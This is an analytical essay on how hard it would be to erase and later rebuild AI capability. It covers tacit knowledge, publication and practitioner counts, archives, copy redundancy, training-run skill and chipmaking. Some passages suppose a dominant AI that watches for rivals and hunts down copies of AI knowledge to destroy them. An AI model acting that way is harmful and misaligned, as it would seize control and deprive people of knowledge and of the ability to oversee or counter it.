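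Restarting production took about eight years from the decision in 2000, but much of that time went to building the plant and to related delays. The agency recovered fairly quickly once it knew its batches were bad. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) notes that the agency had been producing the material successfully since spring 2008, roughly a year after it found the problem.

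In the statement that the Center reprinted, the NNSA said that it had not forgotten the recipe and had met the usual difficulties of starting a complex process from scratch, though it admitted that retirements had made the task harder. But a recipe that doesn't produce usable material is incomplete, and the weapons laboratory's own article, cited in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, was titled *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*.

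People also disagreed about how much lost skill was to blame. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the audit showed terrible mismanagement, not a lack of expertise. The auditors found that the plant's late opening matched the warhead's delay almost exactly, and that better management might have avoided the trouble. Still, the agency needed two years of practice because its experienced workers had retired and its records were poor. Bad management then used up the time set aside for solving that problem.

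Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which monitors the weapons laboratories, says that others had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads. In its view, the recovery showed that the agency only had to give the material some priority. The work was harder than that suggests, but the agency had a pilot plant, some records, old warheads containing the original material, and help from other laboratories and private companies. A group with none of these might have taken far longer, or might never have noticed that an impurity was missing.

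The same kind of problem recurs. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2020) listed reviving dormant production methods among the risks facing another warhead, the W80-4. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves, protects and shares knowledge, including new ways of teaching weapons work.

### Making disarmament hard to reverse

Laboratories treat the loss of skill as a danger, but it could be useful to a country that wanted to give up nuclear weapons for good. Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, argues that how reversible disarmament is depends on what a country keeps. If it only takes its warheads apart and stores the pieces, it could reassemble them fairly easily. Giving up its production plants as well would make rearming much harder. Limiting civil nuclear power would make it harder still, because a country with reactors is better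 placed to start again.

Ritchie does not think any such process can guarantee that disarmament is permanent. A state determined to rebuild nuclear weapons whatever the time, difficulty and cost could probably do so. The practical aim is therefore to make disarmament adequately irreversible by reducing a country's ability and desire to rearm.

Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline from Zahar Koretsky, who studies how technologies end. In weak decline, people have stopped making or using a technology, but its equipment, skills and institutions are still in place, and restarting can be straightforward. In strong decline, the equipment may be gone, the skilled people may have left, and whatever remains no longer fits together. A technology can still be revived after strong decline, but with great difficulty.

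American nuclear testing moved from the first condition towards the second even though the government tried to prevent this. The last test took place in 1992, and a presidential directive the next year required the Department of Energy to be able to test again within 24 to 36 months. The department kept staff at the Nevada site, ran exercises, and maintained a list of retired experts it could call back. A 2021 report by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the test teams had dispersed long ago and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. The report quoted a retired associate director of Los Alamos, who believed that the testing process "would in essence have to be reinvented, not simply resumed".

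How serious this loss is depends on the kind of nuclear test a government wants to conduct. In 2017 the Department of Energy planned on 6 to 10 months for a simple test with some of the usual rules waived, 24 to 36 months for a test with full instruments, and 60 months for a test to develop a new capability. Much of the lost skill was in learning a lot from an explosion, and a government that only wanted to set one off would need less of that skill.

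Ritchie urges caution about claims that a disarmed country could stay ready to rebuild its weapons rapidly. This is a problem for Schell and Wilson, who both relied on rapid rearmament to deter cheating. Wilson's estimate that rearming would take about six months might be right soon after disarmament, when the designers were still available, but much too short thirty years later. Governments would have to keep training people to make weapons they had promised never to make, and they might well lose interest in paying for it.

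### Harder and slower, or impossible

Losing unwritten skill makes a technology harder and slower to rebuild, but none of these cases shows that it makes rebuilding impossible. The first builders had no one to learn from and gained their skill through trial and error. Later people can do the same if they have the materials, the time and the freedom to experiment. They may end up with a somewhat different method, or repeat mistakes that an experienced builder would have warned them about. The loss of skill would not stop them permanently unless something also kept them from experimenting.

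The delay can still matter a great deal. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it slows things down and can steady an unstable situation. They suggest that after a long enough break from building nuclear weapons, intelligence agencies in a fairly open world might detect an attempt to start again before it succeeded. A dominant AI watching for rivals would gain time in the same way, to the extent that AI laboratories and chip factories depend on unwritten skill.

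## Where written knowledge and trained people are found

The physicists who copied the TEA laser could not do it from written sources alone. People rebuilding AI would have far more to read, including more than a million publications and millions of programs, and could consult perhaps half a million people with some record of research or invention in the field. These totals overstate how hard erasure would be, because most of these sources and people would be little help to someone trying to train a large model, and many copies of the publications and programs could be lost at the same time.

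### Papers, patents and code

Researchers published about 258,000 AI works in computer science in 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. If output never fell below the 2013 figure in between, researchers published more than 1.2 million works in those twelve years. The count covers only publications in English, so it misses work published in Chinese. A program picked out the AI works from a large catalogue using details such as titles and abstracts, and it must have misclassified some.

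Few of these works explain how to build a large language model. About 118,000 of those from 2024 dealt with computer vision and about 34,000 with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images (a work can have several labels). Most of the literature also comes from people who do not build the leading systems. Universities produced 68 percent of the publications whose origin is known and companies 11 percent, but companies made 87 of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI listed for 2025.

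Patents are also public, and patent offices granted about 131,000 for AI in 2024, nearly three-quarters of them Chinese. Most of the examples Stanford HAI describes are uses of AI, such as a system that forecasts natural hazards and maps the infrastructure they threaten. A reader would learn little from them about training a general model.

The largest count is of code on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share their work. It had about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, compared with 1,549 in 2011. Most are personal experiments that hardly anyone else has looked at. Only about 207,000, fewer than 4 percent, had stars (a kind of public bookmark) from at least ten users. But the count leaves out Gitee and GitCode, which many Chinese programmers use instead.

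The more popular projects have spread out geographically. American projects made up nearly 80 percent of those with ten stars in 2011 but about 32 percent in 2025. Programmers' contributions to public projects in other economies also grew by 16 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026), though this figure covers software of every kind.

All these figures count works without counting the copies of each one, and erasing a work means destroying every copy. Programmers who contribute to a project normally keep a copy on their own machines, and researchers save papers to their laptops. A popular program may therefore exist in thousands of places that no survey covers.

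### A recipe of 200 lines

The basic method for training a language model would fit on about four printed pages. Karpathy, in *microgpt*, presents a program of 200 lines, written in the common programming language Python, that trains a tiny transformer to invent first names. It uses no specialist software and works as follows:

1. The program reads about 32,000 names and gives each letter of the alphabet a number. An extra symbol marks where a name begins and ends, which makes 27 symbols.
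2. It fills the model's 4,192 weights with small random numbers.
3. It runs one name through the model, a letter at a time. At each position the model combines information from the letters so far and gives a probability to each of the 27 symbols that could come next.
4. It calculates the loss, a measure of error. If the model gave probability *p* to the symbol that actually came next, the loss is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The program averages this over the name.
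5. It works backwards through the calculation to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has done them 1,000 times.

Step 5 uses the chain rule from calculus. For example, suppose the loss is *ab* + *a*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. Raising *a* by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.004, so the program would lower *a*. It adjusts all 4,192 weights this way at once. Training a frontier model involves the same operation on hundreds of billions of weights.

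At the start the model does no better than giving each of the 27 symbols an equal chance, a loss of −ln(1/27), or about 3.3. After 1,000 rounds, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss is about 2.37. Since *e* to the power 2.37 is about 10.7, the model is roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among 11 equally likely symbols. It produces names such as "vialan" and "karia".

Karpathy writes that this is the full algorithm and "everything else is just efficiency". That describes the mathematics fairly, but efficiency requires the chips, the money and most of the staff.

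Karpathy's nanochat, the teaching project of about 8,000 lines, contains a good deal of that efficiency. Its documentation lists what each file does. Separate files download a large collection of web text, break text into tokens, define the transformer, and contain the rule for adjusting its weights. One script runs the pre-training. Others train the model on example conversations and by reinforcement learning, and test it on school mathematics, simple programming and general knowledge. The project also includes an exercise that teaches the model to spell words and count their letters, and a web page for chatting with the finished model.

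A user of nanochat only has to choose the number of layers in the network. The program calculates the other settings from it, including the width of the network and how fast to adjust the weights. Choosing such settings normally takes experience, so Karpathy has turned some knowledge that could have remained tacit into formulas that anyone can copy. The formulas apply to small models and may not work for much larger ones.

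The cost of a given result has also fallen quickly. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, estimates that training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, for a week on 32 chips. In late January 2026, nanochat could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after about three hours on eight rented chips, for $73. In early March, changing the training text cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 and the cost to about $48. RepoPilot, a service that automatically summarises code projects, lists a record of 1.65 hours set ten days later.

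Some of these savings would survive a disaster better than others. The improved algorithms and the choice of training text are written down in the files, so anyone with a copy has them. But Karpathy also credits better chips, which survivors might not have. On one modern chip instead of eight, nanochat gives almost the same result but takes eight times as long, or about 16 hours for a GPT-2-level model. Nanochat can also run on an ordinary processor, but only with a model so small that the results are poor.

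Even the full result is modest, and Karpathy compares using it to talking to a kindergartener. The nanochat code depends on Python, a large free software library called PyTorch, the software that controls the chips, and training text that it downloads. Someone who saved only the 8,000 lines of code would have to find or recreate all of these.

### Half a million authors and inventors

People who have taken a course are the largest group with any training in AI. The online learning company Coursera had recorded more than 10 million enrolments in generative AI courses by July 2025 (Coursera, *Celebrating 10 million GenAI enrollments on AI Appreciation Day*, 2025). It recorded 5.4 million in 2025 as a whole, nearly double the year before (Lewis, *How Coursera is Adapting to AI-Driven Change*, 2026). Because one person can enrol in several courses, these figures do not show how many people enrolled.

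These enrolments also represent very little study. Learners had spent just over 10 million hours on the first 10 million enrolments, or about an hour each. Library Learning Space (2025) lists *AI For Everyone*, *Introduction to Generative AI* and a course on prompt engineering (writing good instructions for a finished model) among the company's most popular courses of 2025. Someone who completes the prompt engineering course has learned to use AI, but probably could not write even the 200-line program.

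Conferences attract a more expert crowd. Stanford HAI counted about 101,000 attendances at the main AI conferences in 2025, including about 26,000 at NeurIPS, the largest. The total includes people who watched online and presumably counts each person once for every conference they attended.

The best available count of AI practitioners covers people who have produced something in the field, such as research, a dataset or a new model. In 2025 there were 220,520 of them in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The total for the 21 countries that Stanford HAI lists was about 523,000. The data leave out China. Researchers there contributed to about 18 percent of AI publications in 2024, and Chinese organisations made 30 of the notable models of 2025, so the world total must be well above half a million. The count may also miss engineers at secretive companies who never publish,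 including some who keep the largest training runs going.

Most of the half million could not train a frontier model. Their most common specialties include health care, image processing and software engineering, and someone who builds programs to read medical scans may have worked only with models that fit on a few chips. Frontier developers handle far more text and chips, and they also have to choose settings whose best values depend on the model's size and the data. Karpathy points out that a wrong choice can waste millions of dollars of compute.

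Experience with small models only partly prepares researchers to train large ones. While improving nanochat, Karpathy found that settings tuned on a small version did not always suit a larger one, though both were tiny by industry standards. He concluded that developers have to check settings at full size. Researchers who have never had a large cluster can't know which of their habits would fail on one, and few organisations have such clusters. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code.

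None of these sources gives the number of people who have worked on a frontier training run, but even a small fraction of half a million people could be enough to build a more modest system. The Olmo 3 paper has 67 authors, and if one in a thousand of the half million had the necessary experience, there would be more than 500 such people. They would be scattered across many countries and employers, and might have trouble finding one another after a disaster.

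Many more people know the basic method. A large share of those who train models for a living could probably write something like microgpt from memory, or work it out again from a mathematics textbook. Deleting every paper and program would not erase the method while those people were alive.

### Books and archives

Printed books are the most robust written source, because reading them takes no electricity or software. The catalogue behind Stanford HAI's count lists about 13,000 of the AI works of 2024 as books, though that category may include single chapters. A textbook can easily hold the mathematics and a short program, but the training data is far too large to print in one. At 500 tokens a page, the 5.5 trillion tokens that Olmo 3 processed in its main training stage would fill about 11 billion pages.

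Almost everything else is on media that wear out. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* puts the lifespan of CD-ROMs at a few decades and that of backup tapes at a nominal 30 years. Normally this does not matter, because people keep copying files to new machines. MacKenzie suggested that a gap of two generations might be long enough to lose unwritten skill. If people stopped copying files for that long, most of the digital files might be unreadable too.

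GitHub tried to solve this problem with the Arctic Code Vault, a store 250 metres deep in a disused coal mine on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard. It holds the public projects that were active on GitHub on 2 February 2020. Their 21 terabytes of data fill 186 reels of photographic film designed to last a thousand years (GitHub, 2020). According to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*, the company included every project with at least 250 stars, and less popular ones with recent changes. It kept only the latest version of each project, and it removed most files over 100 kilobytes that were not readable text, except from the most popular projects.

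The snapshot was taken a year after GPT-2's release, so it very probably includes working code for transformers. It predates nanochat and Olmo 3. The limit on large files would also have excluded most trained models, which contain some of this knowledge themselves.

The company compressed most of the data and printed it on the film as QR codes, the square patterns that phones can scan. To recover the code, a reader has to photograph the patterns, turn them into numbers, undo the compression and convert the numbers into text. GitHub's *Our Approach* promises instructions for the decoding and the file formats, and every reel has a guide in five languages that a person can read directly.

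GitHub's guide says that someone without a computer could in theory decode the film, but that it would be "very tedious and difficult", according to IFLScience's *An apocalypseproof Arctic vault has just received 21 trillion bytes of code*. If a person decoded one byte (about one letter) every second without rest, the whole vault would take more than 600,000 years. A program of 10,000 letters, about the length of microgpt, would take less than three hours at that rate, though the compression would make the real work much slower. The person would still need a computer to run the program.

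GitHub later added the Tech Tree, a mostly readable collection of works explaining computers and the technologies beneath them, for readers who have lost computers altogether. It also added the text of Wikipedia in five languages. GitHub was less worried about whether the film would survive than about whether anybody would "know or care enough" to consult it, and it put the reels in a decorated steel vault partly so that a finder would recognise them as important.

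Software Heritage, a non-profit archive based in France, keeps its collection online and continues to add to it. By March 2026 it held 28 billion source code files from more than 400 million projects (Software Heritage, 2026). It preserves every public version of a program that it finds, so a reader can see how the program changed and sometimes why. It also gives each file an identifier calculated from its contents, which lets a reader check that nobody has altered the copy. But unlike the film in the Arctic, its servers need power and staff.

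### How much safety many copies give

Suppose that 1,000 copies of a document exist and that some disaster gives each a 90 percent chance of loss. If the losses are independent, so that the fate of one copy tells us nothing about the others, the chance that no copy survives is 0.9 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

0.9^1000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^−46

If 1,000 copies each had an independent 90 percent chance of being lost, about 100 would survive on average. Losing all of them would be far less likely than winning a national lottery five times in a row. The 90 percent figure is invented, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. Even with a 99 percent chance of loss for each copy, the chance of losing them all would be only about 1 in 23,000.

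Many copies protect knowledge best when they are independent, but real copies often share a weakness. About three-quarters of the world's public software is on GitHub, according to Software Heritage's *Roberto Di Cosmo on software sovereignty* (2026), an interview with the archive's director. A decision by one company can therefore affect many projects at once. Programmers in Syria had only limited use of the site until governments relaxed sanctions. GitHub then widened their access, and activity in Syria grew sharply.

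Copies on different hosts can still share a file format, and if the software that reads that format is lost, none of them can be used. Nearly all digital copies also depend on electricity. A short power cut only delays access to the files on a disk, but one that lasted for decades could outlast the disks, and every file on them would then be lost.

A common cause changes the arithmetic completely. Let *c* be the chance of a single event that destroys every copy, and suppose that otherwise the copies have independent 90 percent chances of loss as before. The chance that none survives is then

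*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.9^1000

The second part is so small that the answer is practically equal to *c*. If *c* is 1 percent, the chance of total loss is practically 1 percent, and a million extra copies exposed to the same event would not reduce it. The table shows this result and some variations, all with invented figures.

| Assumptions about the 1,000 copies | Chance that no copy survives |
|---|---|
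| Each has an independent 90% chance of loss | About 10^−46 |
| 750 are on one host and survive or vanish together; the other 250 are independent | About 3 × 10^−12 |
| All are on ten independent hosts, each with a 90% chance of loss | 35% |
| A single event has a 1% chance of destroying them all | 1% |
| A lasting power failure has a 5% chance of destroying the 990 digital copies; 10 are on paper | 1.7% |
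| The same power failure, but with 950 digital copies and 50 on paper | 0.03% |

Putting three-quarters of the copies on one host is less dangerous than it sounds, as long as the rest are independent. Putting 1,000 copies on only ten hosts is far worse, because they give no more protection than ten copies. Adding 40 paper copies cuts the risk from a power failure by a factor of almost 70, while adding any number of digital copies leaves it unchanged.

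Software Heritage sets up mirrors (full copies of its archive) in several countries and encourages their operators to use different storage technology, so that one fault can't destroy them all. Its director, Roberto Di Cosmo, calls this "computational biodiversity".

Random disasters are also easier to survive than a deliberate attack. An AI that wanted to destroy the knowledge would look for copies, and a method that found one copy on a public website would probably find thousands like it. Archives publish their locations so that people can use them, which means they protect better against accident and neglect than against a deliberate opponent. A copy on a forgotten laptop might be harder for the AI to find, but the people who needed it might not find it either.

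Rebuilding also takes several kinds of knowledge, so the chance of success depends most on whether the rarest kind survives. Thousands of copies of nanochat would be little use to a group that had lost the software for controlling its chips. If only five copies of that software existed and each had a 90 percent chance of being lost, there would be a 59 percent chance of losing all five.

People are vulnerable to different threats than all the other carriers. A power failure or an obsolete file format does not make anyone forget how to train a model, and someone who remembered the basic method could write it down again after the last file was lost.

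## What is not written down about frontier AI

Someone who had only the 200 lines of microgpt would understand how a language model learns, but couldn't build a frontier model. Much of the missing knowledge is in the judgement of experienced engineers, in code that companies keep to themselves, and in the factories that make AI chips.

### Keeping a large training run going

A large training run uses hundreds or thousands of chips. Each chip handles part of the calculation, and the chips exchange results at every step, so one faulty chip can stop all the others or corrupt their work without anyone noticing. Engineers have to find the faulty chip, take its machine out of service, and restart from the last saved copy of the model.

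In 2022, Meta gave outsiders an unusually close view of this work by publishing its engineers' logbook for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3. According to the accompanying paper, *OPT* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the training run used 992 chips. Over about two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart it by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines.

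The training itself also went wrong several times, with the loss shooting up instead of falling. The team found that it could recover by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. It also tried a simpler rule for adjusting the weights, but progress soon stalled and the team switched back.

Publishing a logbook puts part of this experience in writing. Readers learn that a lower learning rate can rescue a failing run, without having to rediscover it. The logbook is less helpful for deciding when to step in and when to wait, because its entries describe one model on one set of machines. Even the Olmo 3 team, which could draw on years of earlier accounts, lost about a fifth of its main run's machine time.

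### Choosing data and experiments

Developers also have to choose what text to train on. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models plan experiments, includes a sample task that shows why this is hard. A researcher has to pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The pool has nearly 1.5 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, and every language counts equally toward the finished model's score.

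An obvious plan is to give each language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens. The researcher would then have to use the Zulu text between four and five times, including its spam and cookie notices, and cleaning it first would leave even less. An experiment could settle whether the model would gain more from a fifth pass over the same Zulu pages or from fresh German ones, but there are always more possible experiments than time to run them. Much of an experienced researcher's advantage comes from knowing which to try first.

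Choosing data well can save a great deal of compute. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a later version of the Allen Institute's model, got results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer weights. HAI credits the removal of duplicates and poor text. Similar results on a few tests don't show that the two models are equally capable, but the difference in size is large enough that skill could matter a great deal.

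For comparison with the AI models, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human researchers, who planned experiments for an AI coding agent to carry out. The most successful ones first measured how much a result varied by chance between runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The researchers also typically changed one thing per experiment. Both habits are easy to describe once somebody has noticed them, and a beginner could adopt them in a day.

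The experts did not always describe their plans clearly. A monitoring program rejected any description too vague for the coding agent to follow, and missing details caused 75 percent of the rejections of human proposals. The builders of the TEA laser had similarly left out the length of their wires. But the rejection rate was 69 percent lower in the last ten hours of chip time than in the first ten, so the researchers got better at explaining their plans when they were forced to.

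### How GPT-3 spread to other developers

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release its weights. According to Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 was OPT-175B, which Meta published after 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to copy it but had not succeeded.

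Cottier's best estimates of what the original and the copy required are:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including trial and error | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The GPT-3 figures are especially uncertain. Cottier estimates that its total compute cost between $15 million and $130 million. Part of the saving came from better chips. Published methods and free software for large training runs had also made the job easier.

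Cottier concluded that the main obstacle for developers who wanted such a model had been access to compute, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. Data and ideas had been much smaller obstacles. In an average project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries. That ratio probably understates the importance of expertise, since salaries don't cover the years people spent acquiring it.

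Skill and money can partly replace each other. Cottier's model of the trade-off comes to this:

total compute cost = *P* × *K* × *D* / *U*

*P* is what the final run would cost at the list price if every chip ran at its full theoretical speed. For GPT-3, this was about $820,000 in 2022. *K* is the project's total compute divided by the compute in the final run, so a team that makes many false starts has a high *K*. *D* is the fraction of the list price that the team pays, and *U* is the fraction of the theoretical speed that it achieves.

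A leading laboratory with its own chips might have *K* = 2, *D* = 0.3 and *U* = 0.5, and would pay about $1 million. A less experienced team renting its chips might have *K* = 5, *D* = 0.63 and *U* = 0.3, and would pay about $8.6 million. Some of that difference comes from owning chips. If the first team had to rent at *D* = 0.63, it would pay about $2.1 million, so on these figures its skill reduces the cost by a factor of about four.

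Cottier estimated that a group with around $10 million for compute would need only about four people, with two years of full-time experience between them on models of at least a billion weights. A group with $2 million would need talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. These estimates are partly intuitive, but they suggest that a group short of experts could still succeed if it had enough chips to waste. The loss of skill is therefore a greater barrier when chips are scarce.

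Cottier's four people would also have had help that survivors of a disaster might lack, such as published papers, working software and companies willing to rent out chips. But survivors would start with knowledge whose absence had held back the strongest laboratories in 2020. DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers but, according to Cottier, had been slower to see how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size. Anyone who has used a modern chatbot knows that the models are useful, and a single sentence can convey that they improve predictably with size.

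### Company secrets and the effect of compute

In 2022, Cottier estimated a 70 percent chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more closed about their results. Developers have since become much more secretive. According to Stanford HAI, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had private training code in 2020. In 2025, only 4 of the 95 notable models had open-source training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed how many weights several of their largest recent models have, how much data they were trained on or how long the training took.

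Secret code is still explicit knowledge, and an employee with access could copy it in seconds. But it may exist only on machines that one company controls. If those machines were destroyed, the staff would remember the main ideas but probably few of the exact settings. Secrecy therefore makes written knowledge easier to lose, but also harder for an enemy to find.

In normal times, competitors don't stay behind for long. A 2024 Epoch AI report, cited in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), put open-weight models roughly 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag on its general capability index had averaged four months since January. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months. The best open-weight model in that field was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

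These lags don't mean that the followers learned the leaders' secrets. A competitor may find a different way to get the same result, hire people who know the original method, or train its model on the leader's outputs. All three depend on a working industry with plenty of chips, so a four-month lag in 2026 can't be used to estimate how long survivors would take to rebuild a frontier model.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much private technique matters. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each one's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

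ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + *b* × log(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

Here *y* is the score as a fraction, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Ten times as much compute raised the log odds by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent. The period effect is the benefit of methods the whole field had adopted by the time a model came out. The company effect is the advantage of one developer's models over others with the same compute and release period, whether from secret methods, better data, better engineers or something else. The remainder is everything else that distinguishes a model.

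For the highest-scoring models, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The compute used for the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in method were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Differences between companies explained about 14 percent of the variation across all 809 models. They mattered more for smaller models, where some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

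A company's methods worked better for some models than for others. Among models from the major developers, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles after controlling for company and release date. Some of those models were probably meant for special purposes that MMLU-Pro doesn't test. Still, a developer that could reliably repeat its best work would presumably produce models that varied less in efficiency.

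The 80 to 90 percent does not measure how much of a frontier model anyone could reproduce by buying chips. The data include only models that developers finished and released. A team that bought a huge cluster but could not keep it running would not appear in them, so the measured effect of compute includes the skill to use it. Compute is also estimated from the number of weights and training tokens, which leaves out most of the reinforcement learning that developers have come to rely on since the data ended in March 2025.

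Even so, the study fits well with Cottier's. Survivors who had forgotten every company secret could still build useful models if they had the published methods and a great many chips. Catching up with the old frontier would take them longer, and making new chips might take longer still.

### Why few companies can make advanced chips

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print tiny circuits on discs of silicon. Each machine costs about $250 million, and the most advanced ones weigh 180 tons and are about the size of a school bus. The machine makes the light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which heats the tin to about 200,000 degrees Celsius. Mirrors that take months to produce then focus the light.

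The mirrors in ASML's chipmaking machines come from another company, Carl Zeiss of Germany, so a complete record of what ASML's engineers know would not be enough to build the whole machine. TSMC's staff have other skills, needed to run the machines day after day without ruining too many chips. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but it took until 2019 and billions of euros before customers could buy chips made with the technology.

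China cannot buy EUV machines, so it is trying to build its own. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025. Its sources are anonymous, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to questions. By December the prototype was producing EUV light but had not made any working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

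Like the physicists who copied the TEA laser, the laboratory had to learn from people who had built a working example. Recruiters approached recently retired Chinese-born engineers from ASML, and a wider government drive to hire chip experts from abroad offered signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. The engineers worked under false names. Reuters' sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without them.

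China has also bought parts from older ASML machines on the second-hand market to study. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together. A camera at each desk records the work, and graduates who reassemble a part get a bonus. The footage may capture movements that nobody would think to describe, but not how a part feels when it fits properly.

The Chinese prototype is weakest in its optics. Researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's, and the machine fills nearly an entire factory floor because attempts to match the size of ASML's failed. The optics would be expected to lag if skill spreads mainly when people change jobs, since most of the recruits came from ASML rather than Zeiss. But export controls also keep China from buying the parts, so the delay is not a reliable measure of how hard the skill is to acquire.

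If China meets the 2028 or 2030 target, it will have gone from a prototype to working chips in three to five years. ASML took about 18 years to go from a prototype to chips on the market, a slightly different milestone, since working chips from a test machine could still be too few or too expensive to sell. Even allowing for that, the engineers seem to have brought years of experience with them. They also knew, as ASML had not in 2001, that the method could work on a commercial scale.

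News since then suggests that turning a working machine into an industry is slow. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported in October 2026 that a Shanghai start-up had shown its own EUV light source. It was still three to five years from mass production, and the main problems were its power and long-term stability.

China is further along with an older technology, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which uses light of a longer wavelength and a layer of water between the lens and the silicon. According to Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, a state-owned company in Shanghai began mass-producing these machines in 2026 and reportedly planned to make about five that year and 20 the next. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts ASML's output at 130 a year.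 The Chinese machines were far from matching ASML's, and analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that a chip factory needs tools that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of production runs.

China has spent six years working on EUV machines, with thousands of engineers, a large economy and access to the world's used equipment. People who had lost most of those things would surely need longer. If the experienced staff of ASML, Zeiss and TSMC had also died, the survivors might have to repeat much of the original two decades of work, though old machines and records would give them a start.

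A society could return to AI without EUV machines, however. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips, which came out in 2017, two years before the first commercial chips made with EUV light. With only the older machines, a society could make chips good enough to train a model like GPT-3, and better methods would let it get more from each chip than OpenAI did. It would have much more trouble building a system that could compete with the frontier systems of 2026.

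### AI models that hold skill

When someone died without training a successor, their unwritten skill used to be lost. AI models have begun to change this for some kinds of work. A model trained on enormous amounts of text and code by skilled people can learn to do things that no one has managed to write down as rules. Its weights hold that ability, and anyone with access can copy them exactly.

A skill captured in a model's weights can be copied even if nobody can write it down. Nobody could learn to train a model by reading its weights, but copying them takes no apprenticeship. A bomb designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that his knowledge was too dynamic for a textbook. A model trained on many examples of his work might still have picked up some of that knowledge, even if he could never put it into words.

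Open-weight models can already explain the published methods for building AI, write training code and help find mistakes in it. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks that had made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI models decide which experiments to run, which is a different skill from writing code. They gave each model eight research problems, in areas such as selecting training data and adapting finished models to new uses. The model proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it on a single H100 chip, and the model used the results to plan the next one. Each attempt could use at most 40 hours of chip time. Human experts worked under the same rules, and the models were compared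 with the best human attempt at each problem.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which in its simplest form is

compute the best expert needed to reach a score / compute the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it used compute more than twice as efficiently as the experts. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03.

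The results for downloadable models matter more to whether the knowledge lasts, because Opus 5.5 exists only where Anthropic and its partners keep it. Kimi K3 scored 0.45 and GLM 5.3 scored 0.59, which means someone relying on GLM 5.3 would need about 1.7 times as much compute as the best expert to get equally far. That is a modest disadvantage for a group with no expert, and many people who train models for a living would probably also do worse than the best of several specialists.

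The downloadable models did have help from a closed one, Claude Opus 4.8, which was the coding agent in every attempt. The scores of GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 therefore don't show how well either would do if it also had to write and run the code. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs, it scored about the same as when it only planned the experiments. They did not try this with the downloadable models.

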